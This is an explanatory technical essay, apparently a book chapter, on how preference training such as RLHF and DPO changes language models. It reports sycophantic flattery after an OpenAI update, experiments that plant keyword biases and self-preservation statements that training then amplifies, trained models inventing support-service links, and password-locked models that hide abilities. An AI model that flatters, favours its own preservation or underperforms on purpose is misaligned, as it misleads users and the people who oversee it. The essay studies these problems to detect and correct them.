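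OpenAI's explanation is more tentative than this. The update also included changes to better incorporate memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It published neither the weights nor a measurement of each change's effect, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory of earlier conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

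The tests before release were as ambiguous as the ratings. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, which one would expect whether it was a better assistant or a more flattering one. The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat personality problems as a reason to block them.

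### Alignment tampering

Comparisons usually involve responses written by the model being trained, so a habit of that model can enter the data even if the labellers don't favour it. As an extreme case, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, with roughly equal probability. They then ran ordinary RLHF on this model, using GPT-4.1 in place of human labellers.

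When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. But in the comparisons drawn from the altered model, only the preferred response contained the keyword in 41.2 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12 per cent. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, at 36.1 and 1.3 per cent respectively.

The reward model learned the association. On new pairs with otherwise similar content, it scored the response with the keyword higher 76.9 per cent of the time. Both DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19 to 100 per cent. Generating 16 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the share to 60 per cent. This selection procedure also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, the promotion of Coca-Cola and statements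 favouring the model's own preservation.

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that scored the keyword slightly unfavourably, but selecting responses with them still increased its use, because the good responses were still the ones containing it. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns limited the keyword to 59 and 67 per cent under PPO, but the models trained with them beat the starting model in only 64 and 70 per cent of comparisons. A model trained with a third design, which let the keyword reach 100 per cent, won more than 90 per cent. Repeating RLHF with fresh comparisons eventually limited the keyword too, but quality also improved more slowly.

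Breaking the link between the keyword and quality did prevent the increase. When responses with and without "AI" were about equally good, selection no longer favoured the keyword. Even a slight difference in quality brought the effect back, and the rate rose from 11 to 33 per cent.

The researchers created this link deliberately, so their experiments show what RLHF does with it but not how often such links arise. They acknowledge that whether it appears naturally in standard training is an open question. In their most realistic test, they used the contaminated comparisons to train two models that did not have the link. Use of the keyword rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. A company that reuses comparisons collected from somebody else's model is in a similar position, and this evidence suggests that its own model would pick up a much weaker version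 of the habit.

### Matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to add pairs that differ in a single attribute and label them according to the company's intention. To reduce flattery, for example, an editor or a language model inserts undeserved praise into a good response and marks the new version as worse. The essay, the advice and the layout are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the label.

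Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs of this kind. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The models still disagreed with the human majority in almost a third of cases, so the training reduced their overall bias more than it improved their individual judgements.

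Labelling every exaggerated version as worse can also create the opposite bias. Some questions need a long answer, but a reward model trained only on pairs in which the longer response loses may learn to penalize length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes such a result from Bu and colleagues, who tried two methods of removing length bias, one of which balanced response lengths in the data. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts for which people wanted the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. The company should therefore include pairs in which warm praise is deserved and the response that gives it is preferred.

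Developers can also look for useful pairs in comparisons they already have. For a test set, *BiasReducer* (2026) selected 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that only counts words and headings would fail on every pair. Developers can use such a set to expose a bias, but not to measure how strongly labellers favour length, because it leaves out the pairs in which the longer response won. To estimate $w_2$ in the worked example, the company needed the 27 per cent of pairs that went the other way as well as the 73 per cent.

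### Separate rewards and written rules

A developer can ask labellers to judge each attribute separately, rather than infer the reasons for one overall verdict. Wu and colleagues introduced an early version of this, Fine-Grained RLHF, in 2023. Labellers marked the parts of an answer that were irrelevant, false or incomplete, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. Training could then penalise one false sentence without lowering the reward for the correct sentences around it. The scores were added together, and developers could change the balance between them by adjusting the weight given to each. However, someone still had to choose those weights, and each reward model could still learn a misleading cue for its own fault.

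A related approach keeps the overall reward and subtracts a score for an unwanted attribute:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the response shows the attribute, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In the worked example, $s$ is length, and $\lambda = 0.5$ exactly cancels the labellers' preference. For attributes that are harder to count, $s$ can come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this subtraction works cleanly only if the attributes are statistically independent, so that reducing one doesn't affect the others.

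The researchers tested what happens when the attributes are related. Training on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 comparisons, made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The researchers tried to prevent one of these increases at a time, either by adjusting the reward or by other means such as leaving the relevant tokens out of training. They measured the results by searching for the characters themselves rather than relying on a judge. All the methods strongly affected formatting they hadn't targeted. Many of the detectors apparently responded to formatted text in general. Using narrower detectors affected untargeted formatting less, but also reduced formatting less overall.

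This spillover was mostly harmless, because a developer who dislikes excessive bold type may be glad to lose the emoji too. Other links are more troublesome. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias can redirect training towards another, and that a fix for length is most likely to redirect it towards sycophancy or expressed confidence. Fein and colleagues corrected their reward models' biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from the models' activations, but the same technique did not work well for sycophancy.

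Written rubrics make the reasons for a score explicit. A grader, usually another language model, checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Gunjal and colleagues trained models this way on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Rule-based rewards apply the same idea to narrower statements, such as "the refusal contains an apology". A program can check some of these statements.

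The company's rubric might give three points for identifying the essay's main weakness, two for praising only qualities that the essay has, and one for a friendly tone. A flattering response would earn one point out of six, an honest but brusque one five, and an honest and friendly one all six. Unlike a comparison, the scores for each criterion show why one response beat another.

A rubric still leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. A response that listed twenty trivial faults after the main weakness would also score six out of six. Training can change an unlisted attribute a lot, as it changed formality in Chang and colleagues' rewriting experiment. The scores also depend on the grader. The language models that so often chose flattering responses were comparing whole responses. A specific question, such as whether the essay has a vivid opening, should leave less room for that bias.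 The company can check by having people grade a sample with the same rubric.

### Naming the feature to use or ignore

Lamb and colleagues propose Focus Instruction Tuning, in which instructions specify which feature of the input should determine the model's answer. Each training example pairs an ordinary task with an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore another, or do both. The correct output depends on that instruction.

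For example, a passage might describe an engineering job interview with a man and a woman, followed by the question of who asked a technical question. If the instruction is to ignore gender, or if no instruction is added, the target is the answer that the passage supports. If the instruction is to focus on gender, the target is the answer that the stereotype suggests. The same passage therefore has different targets depending only on the instruction. In their synthetic datasets, the researchers also made each value of the misleading feature occur equally often with every label, so that the feature helped only when the instruction named it.

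Lamb and colleagues report that the resulting models followed such instructions on sentiment, inference and question-answering tasks, even for features not seen in training, and kept their general ability to follow instructions. The formal method assumes a classification task, where a fixed set of labels makes it clear which answer the misleading feature would produce. Feedback on essays has no fixed labels, so the company would have to write two responses to each essay, one based on the text and one based on what the author seems to hope for.

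Such training also preserves the unwanted behaviour, because half of it teaches the model to produce that behaviour on request. This suits the company, which only wants to suppress the behaviour, but would be wrong for the hospital, which wants to remove it.

### Reading the comparisons before training

All of these remedies require the developer to suspect a particular attribute. Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding attributes that nobody has thought to check. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few features from a larger set, on the results. It learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and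 the researchers discard descriptions that fail a check on other pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

They applied this to seven public datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because users voted for the answer to a harmful request. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. Three-quarters of those labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest they marked the topic down because it was irrelevant to the question. But a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Jokes raised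 the chance of winning on Reddit and lowered it in an Anthropic dataset, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory preferences.

The features recover about two-thirds of the predictive power that a reward model gains from the same data, so they miss part of what drives the choices. They are also only correlated with the choices, so the labellers may have been reacting to something else. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses a language model to propose written principles that would explain the choices. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, it found fewer statistically significant preferences and missed the harmful preferences in LMArena.

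Once a feature is visible, the developer can correct the comparisons behind it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Its other scores, including those for mathematics and instruction following, did not change measurably. The correction was precise, but they did not train a language model against the reward model.

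Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, makes a stronger claim in *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026. It says it can predict which behaviours a set of comparisons will strengthen before anyone trains on them. The method, described in a paper by Bhalla and colleagues, runs both responses through the model about to be trained and records which internal features are more active for the preferred one. In a test with DPO on Dolci, the predictions for broad features accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much those features changed. For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58 per cent. This is a vendor's evidence for its own product. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The announcement refers to reinforcement learning,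 but these tests used DPO.

The audit found problems that a developer would be unlikely to test for. Some pairs rewarded compliance with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and models trained on Dolci complied with harmful requests more often. Others rewarded links to support services, and the trained model then invented such links. After training, the model praised users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics, but its scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed.

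These problems were easier to find than to fix. Adjusting the reward restored and even strengthened refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently, in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For four behaviours tied to specific prompts, including the praise for bad physics, the best remedy lowered the average rate, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. In one case, the researchers filtered out the comparisons responsible for a behaviour, but it still increased. They found a larger group of similar examples in the instruction-tuning data and suggest that DPO had amplified what the model learned from them.

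The result for general sycophancy is the most relevant to the flattering assistant. The model was already sycophantic after instruction tuning, and few comparisons in Dolci were relevant to sycophancy. Penalising sycophancy in the reward only returned it to about its earlier level, and a much larger penalty lowered benchmark accuracy without further reducing sycophancy. Editing existing comparisons may therefore achieve little if the paired responses rarely differ in flattery. The company would need to collect new pairs that differ in flattery, or look for the source of the flattery in its instruction-tuning examples.

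### What feedback leaves undecided

Better feedback specifies the target more exactly, but it doesn't determine which internal change produces the new behaviour, because the training objectives still depend only on the model's outputs. Even if the company's comparisons reward only candour, the assistant could become more candid because its assessment of an essay now influences its answer more, or because it has learned a separate rule for essay prompts and behaves as before on other prompts.

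Bhalla and colleagues saw signs of such a difference when they used the same comparisons, but different interventions, to train models to refuse harmful requests more often. In some runs, they artificially strengthened the model's internal direction for refusal while it trained on the preferred responses. Afterwards, pushing the model along that direction affected its refusals less than it did in models trained with an adjusted reward. The effect was still weaker, but by a smaller margin, when they measured the direction again in the trained model. This suggests that training had partly changed how the model produced a refusal, as well as how often it refused.

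## What training changes in the model, and how to tell whether a capability is still there

Suppose the company trains its assistant on the new data and flattery falls from 40 to 10 per cent, as in the earlier example. The score alone doesn't show whether training removed the ability to flatter or only suppressed it. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which gives a first indication of which outcome to expect.

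### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

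Written in terms of this new distribution, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the model matches $\pi^*$. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the reference model with its existing responses reweighted.

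In this invented example, the reference model has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 30% | 1 | 91.7% | 46.3% |
| Short and correct | 20% | 0.8 | 8.3% | 25.3% |
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | 0.007% | 28.4% |

At β = 0.1, the three weights before normalising are $0.3e^{10}$, $0.2e^{8}$ and 0.5, or about 6,608, 596 and 0.5. The two correct answers differ by only 0.2 in reward, but the odds in favour of the long one rise from 1.5:1 to about 11:1. If the reward model gave the long answer those extra 0.2 points only for its length, the trained model would now be long-winded about 92% of the time. The model now gives the wrong answer in only about one response in 14,000, but it can still produce it.

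At β = 1, the wrong answer is still more likely than the short correct one, because the reference model favoured it by 2.5 to 1 and a reward advantage of 0.8 multiplies the correct answer's odds by only 2.2. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the optimum can keep the reference model's wrong preferences. They also warn that DPO's loss can fall while the model still prefers the rejected response, because the loss measures improvement over the reference model.

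The formula also implies a kind of precision, because two responses with equal rewards keep their old ratio of probabilities. A reward for candour alone would therefore not change the relative odds of two equally candid responses, even if they differed in tone or length.

Real training only approximates this optimum. The formula sets the probabilities for each prompt independently, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training also stops after a limited number of steps and can reward only the responses that the model writes. The 0.007 per cent in the table therefore applies only to the formula, and a trained model could give the wrong answer much more or less often.

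### When the preferred response also becomes less likely

DPO aims at the same optimum, but its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. The loss can therefore fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

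Preference training on a single prompt with one-word answers can make the preferred answer less likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

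Razin and colleagues trace this to how similar the two responses are inside the model. The model scores each next word by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers stored for that word. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the difference between the numbers for "No" and those for "Never". What the two words share, such as negation, largely cancels out, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

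The effect can defeat the purpose of the training. When the researchers used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. Removing the training pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an instruction-tuning term to the loss.

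Training directly on matched pairs with DPO may lower the probability of both responses, because a good response and a copy with undeserved praise inserted are very similar. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their matched pairs to fine-tune reward models, which avoids the problem at that stage because a reward model assigns scores rather than probabilities. A company that prefers DPO should track the probability of the preferred responses as well as the gap between preferred and rejected ones.

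Much of the lost probability goes to the response the model was already most likely to write. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. Suppose a model gives four responses probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent, and one training step pushes down the last. If the step adjusts the four scores directly, it raises each of the other three in proportion to that response's current probability, so the most likely response's score rises most. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become 80.3, 13.9, 5.6 and 0.2 per cent. The most likely response gains 10.3 percentage points, of which only 0.8 come from the rejected response and the rest from the two middle ones. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is stronger when the rejected response was already unlikely. A preferred response that the model didn't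 write is often one of the less likely ones, so the squeezing effect can lower its probability more than DPO's upward push raises it.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured this in Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The table gives changes in the natural logarithm of a response's probability, so a change of −11.9 means the whole response became about 150,000 times less likely.

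| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under DPO, the most likely output gained 5.85 while everything else fell. DPO would look like the best of the four methods if judged by the gap alone. Cal-DPO ties the size of the change to a fixed target, and Gate-DPO pushes a rejected response down less once it is improbable. Both produced a smaller gap but far less disturbance. Mouiche and Bahi tested their own method, Gate-DPO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but these figures come from the smallest model.

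*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports likelihood displacement on test data as well as on the training examples. However, displacement doesn't occur after every update. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on one pair, and the preferred response became more likely, as intended. With many pairs in the same step, many preferred responses became less likely, which the researchers attribute partly to updates for one response affecting others with related meanings. They also prove that DPO's loss doesn't constrain the likelihood of responses that never appear in the data, though the reference model may still influence those responses in practice.

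### The wrapper experiments

These results are about probabilities, and a very low probability could mean that training either suppressed a capability or removed it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined the internals of networks to find out which had happened. They used small models because they needed to know exactly which capabilities a model had before fine-tuning.

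In the first set-up, a tool called Tracr converted a short program directly into the weights of a network, which could then count how often the letter *a* occurred in a string without any training. In the second, a small language model learned to count letters, among other tasks, from strings generated by an artificial grammar. Both models were then fine-tuned to count *b* instead.

Jain and colleagues planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving each string exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing capability a *wrapper*.

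When *b* had been very rare in pretraining, the grammar model behaved as if it had learned this shortcut. It answered well on strings where the coincidence held and poorly elsewhere, and it seemed to have forgotten how to count *a*. The researchers then tested whether that ability was really gone:

- They pruned the network, meaning that they deleted selected neurons. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a*, and performance on the new task fell.
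- They trained simple probes on the output of each layer. The probes could usually still read off the number of *a*s, though less well after fine-tuning at the higher learning rate when *b* had been rare in pretraining.
- They trained the model to count *a* again. It needed between 100 and 1,000 steps when *b* had been common in pretraining, and about 3,000 when it had been rare. A comparison model that had originally learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate.

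The researchers could inspect the Tracr model's computation directly. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the model still attended to the letter *a*. Its attention changed only when they used a higher learning rate and removed the coincidence from the data. Fine-tuning can therefore alter the underlying computation, but in these experiments it did so only when the original computation was no longer useful and the updates were large enough.

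The third set-up was closer to ordinary language. Jain and colleagues trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, to write stories with requested features such as a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing twists, and finally trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist after different amounts of retraining:

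| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuned models (range) | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists more often than the control before retraining, so they had a head start. The other two started at 12 per cent, the same as the control. After 30 steps of retraining they reached 44 and 56 per cent, while the control reached 31. After 300 steps they reached 69 and 81 per cent, while the control reached 44. The results for these two models are better evidence that the ability had survived. But almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only a few stories.

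These experiments used small models and ordinary fine-tuning rather than RLHF. They show that a skill can disappear from a model's behaviour while the mechanism for it remains, but they don't show how often this happens in a large assistant.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for DPO in a real language model, GPT-2 medium. They trained the model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to make it less toxic. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

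Before training, the researchers had looked for neurons that promoted toxic words. Each neuron in these layers responds to certain patterns in the model's internal state by adding a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, to that state, which makes some words more likely. For some neurons, those words were insults and obscenities.

DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, like the rest of the model's parameters. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the capability. To check this explanation, they made the bypassed neurons respond more strongly, and toxicity returned to 0.458.

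In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that this account was incomplete. They copied the post-DPO activity of the toxic neurons into the original versions of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. If those neurons explained the improvement, the original models should have become about as harmless as the trained ones. The copied activity accounted for about 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only about 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

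The rest came from small shifts across the network. In every model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, so toxicity fell overall. The researchers sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether each promoted or opposed toxicity and whether its activity was initially positive or negative. Copying the activity of all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

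This correction changes the explanation of where DPO acts, but it doesn't show that DPO removed the capability, because Yang and colleagues tested how toxicity fell and not whether it could return. The correction also means a developer can't expect to find a compact wrapper like the one in the counting models. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's KL penalty favours many small changes over a few large ones, but they didn't test this.

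### How many parameters change

Training might change only a minority of a model's parameters even when the changes are spread across the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO. Only 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters had changed, but nearly every parameter matrix had some changes.

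Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers often store parameters in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value. For a parameter of 0.1, the smallest change it can register is about 0.0004. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) considers a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003, at which one step can move a parameter by at most about 0.00003. Training calculates an adjustment for most parameters, but rounding discards many of these adjustments. The same paper cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses a more precise 32-bit format throughout.

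Reinforcement learning still tends to make smaller changes than instruction tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared published models, allowing for BF16's precision, and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The 36 per cent figure is from a model that Nvidia trained for unusually long. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that the number of changed parameters grows as training continues.

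A developer can't tell from any of these percentages whether training changed only the intended behaviour. DPO greatly reduced GPT-2's toxicity while barely changing any of its parameters, but a small change to parameters that serve many purposes could also affect many other behaviours. A large number of changed parameters doesn't prove that training has damaged anything, either.

### Is alignment superficial?

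If post-training mostly redirects abilities that a model already has, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LIMA* (2023) by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without RLHF. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. The researchers proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use when answering users.

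The result shows how little data a base model needs to become a presentable assistant. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because people comparing answers to everyday questions respond to clarity and format as well as skill. Gudibande and colleagues showed this weakness the same year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters, but targeted tests showed that they had gained little factual knowledge or problem-solving ability.

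That finding is consistent with the hypothesis, since imitation improved style and little else. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx challenged the hypothesis more directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data and scored them on tasks with objective answers. A handful of examples was enough to teach the expected style, but accuracy in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more examples, roughly following a power law. The models could also learn to use facts that postdated their pretraining data.

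The hypothesis therefore seems to hold best for manner, which is mainly what the flattering assistant needs to change, so that assistant is a favourable case. When a model has only part of a skill, fine-tuning on enough data can change more than presentation.

### Can reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Researchers who train models to solve mathematics and programming problems have also disagreed about this question. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, argue that RLHF can only amplify what the base model can already do. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by a factor, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero.

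Their conclusion depends on a very broad definition of ability, under which a model can answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. Language models normally calculate probabilities with a function that gives every possible token more than zero. By this definition, almost any language model can already prove any theorem that has a proof short enough for it to write.

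The size of the starting probability matters more. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the theoretical optimum raises a probability of 1 per cent to 99.6 per cent, which turns an unreliable skill into a dependable one for the user. It raises a probability of one in a trillion to only about one in 45 million. In practice, training would probably not improve the rarer answer, because the model would never write it and so never receive the reward.

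Yue and colleagues tested the claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), using a measure called *pass@k*. A model makes *k* attempts at a problem and passes if any of them is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce most of the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and that training made this reasoning more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

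An invented example shows how the number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on half the problems and never solves the others. Its score rises from 2 to 45 per cent with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99.4 to 50 per cent with 256. Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve half the problems.

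A high pass@k score shows that the base model could already solve the problems before training, provided that its correct answers were not lucky guesses. This is doubtful when the answer is a single number, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly would get at least one right answer in 256 attempts 92 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) therefore proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. The paper found that, by this measure, trained models kept their advantage at larger values of *k*.

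Failure in every attempt is also hard to interpret, because a model with a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem will usually fail 256 times in a row. One success in hundreds of attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

Longer training has produced contrary evidence. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, so that the KL penalty no longer held the model near its starting point. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some tasks where it was already strong, the trained model's range narrowed, as Yue and colleagues had found.

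The formula helps explain why replacing the reference model could matter. At β = 0.1, one round of ideal reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, and a second round multiplies them by the same factor again. Real training would not reach either optimum, but after several rounds the original base model no longer sets the limit.

Pretraining data for large models is so varied that nobody can be sure a skill is new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine functions in ways it hadn't seen in training, including longer chains. Training it to imitate correct examples of the same combinations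 didn't produce this ability. The general skill of combining functions therefore appears to have been new.

These results are compatible if short training mainly makes existing solutions more reliable and longer training builds new skills by combining old ones. Running a few hundred steps of RLHF to change a model's habit is closer to the first case. Training could still add a capability, particularly if the reward favours solving difficult tasks.

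### Testing whether a capability remains

The easiest test is to ask the assistant for a fawning speech. If it doesn't write one, the company doesn't yet know whether the assistant has lost the ability or just no longer responds to that kind of request.

A better test of whether the skill is still there is to fine-tune the changed model briefly on a few examples of it, and do the same to a comparable model that never had the skill. If the changed model improves much sooner, it has probably kept part of the skill. If both improve at the same rate, the changed model may have learned the skill from the examples.

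*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines how well such training reveals hidden abilities. The researchers trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Tests without the password would have underestimated these models, but the researchers knew what each one could do.

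A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the full ability without the password. Training on one task could also restore performance on other tasks, including some the researchers had hidden behind different passwords. The demonstrations can't have taught the models those other skills, which is strong evidence that the skills were already present. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the models' answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, but less reliably.

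The method's positive results are therefore more trustworthy than its negative ones. A model may fail to improve because the ability is gone, or because the examples were poor or the training settings unsuitable. Greenblatt and colleagues note that good demonstrations may not exist if a model's hidden ability exceeds the testers' own. They also deliberately fine-tuned their models to follow the password rule, and a capability that has faded as a by-product of other training might be harder to recover.

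The company should also test both models several times early in training, with the same examples and learning rate, because the difference between them can disappear later. In the TinyStories experiment, the control wrote twists in 81 per cent of its stories after 3,000 steps, about as often as the fine-tuned models. A tester who measured only then would have concluded that the fine-tuned models had lost the ability before this training began, but the difference was visible at 30 and 300 steps.

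The control is usually the hardest part to obtain. Jain and colleagues could pretrain a second small model without twists, but few companies can afford to pretrain a second large one. A cheaper substitute is to teach the changed model a skill of similar difficulty that it can't have learned before, such as using an invented notation. If the model recovers the missing skill after 20 examples but needs 2,000 to learn the new one, the missing skill was probably still there. This comparison is less reliable because the tester has to judge whether the two skills are equally difficult.

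## Checking whether other abilities were damaged

The company must also check whether the training for candour damaged any of the abilities it promised to protect, such as chemistry. Researchers have looked for this kind of damage since the first AI assistants.

### The alignment tax

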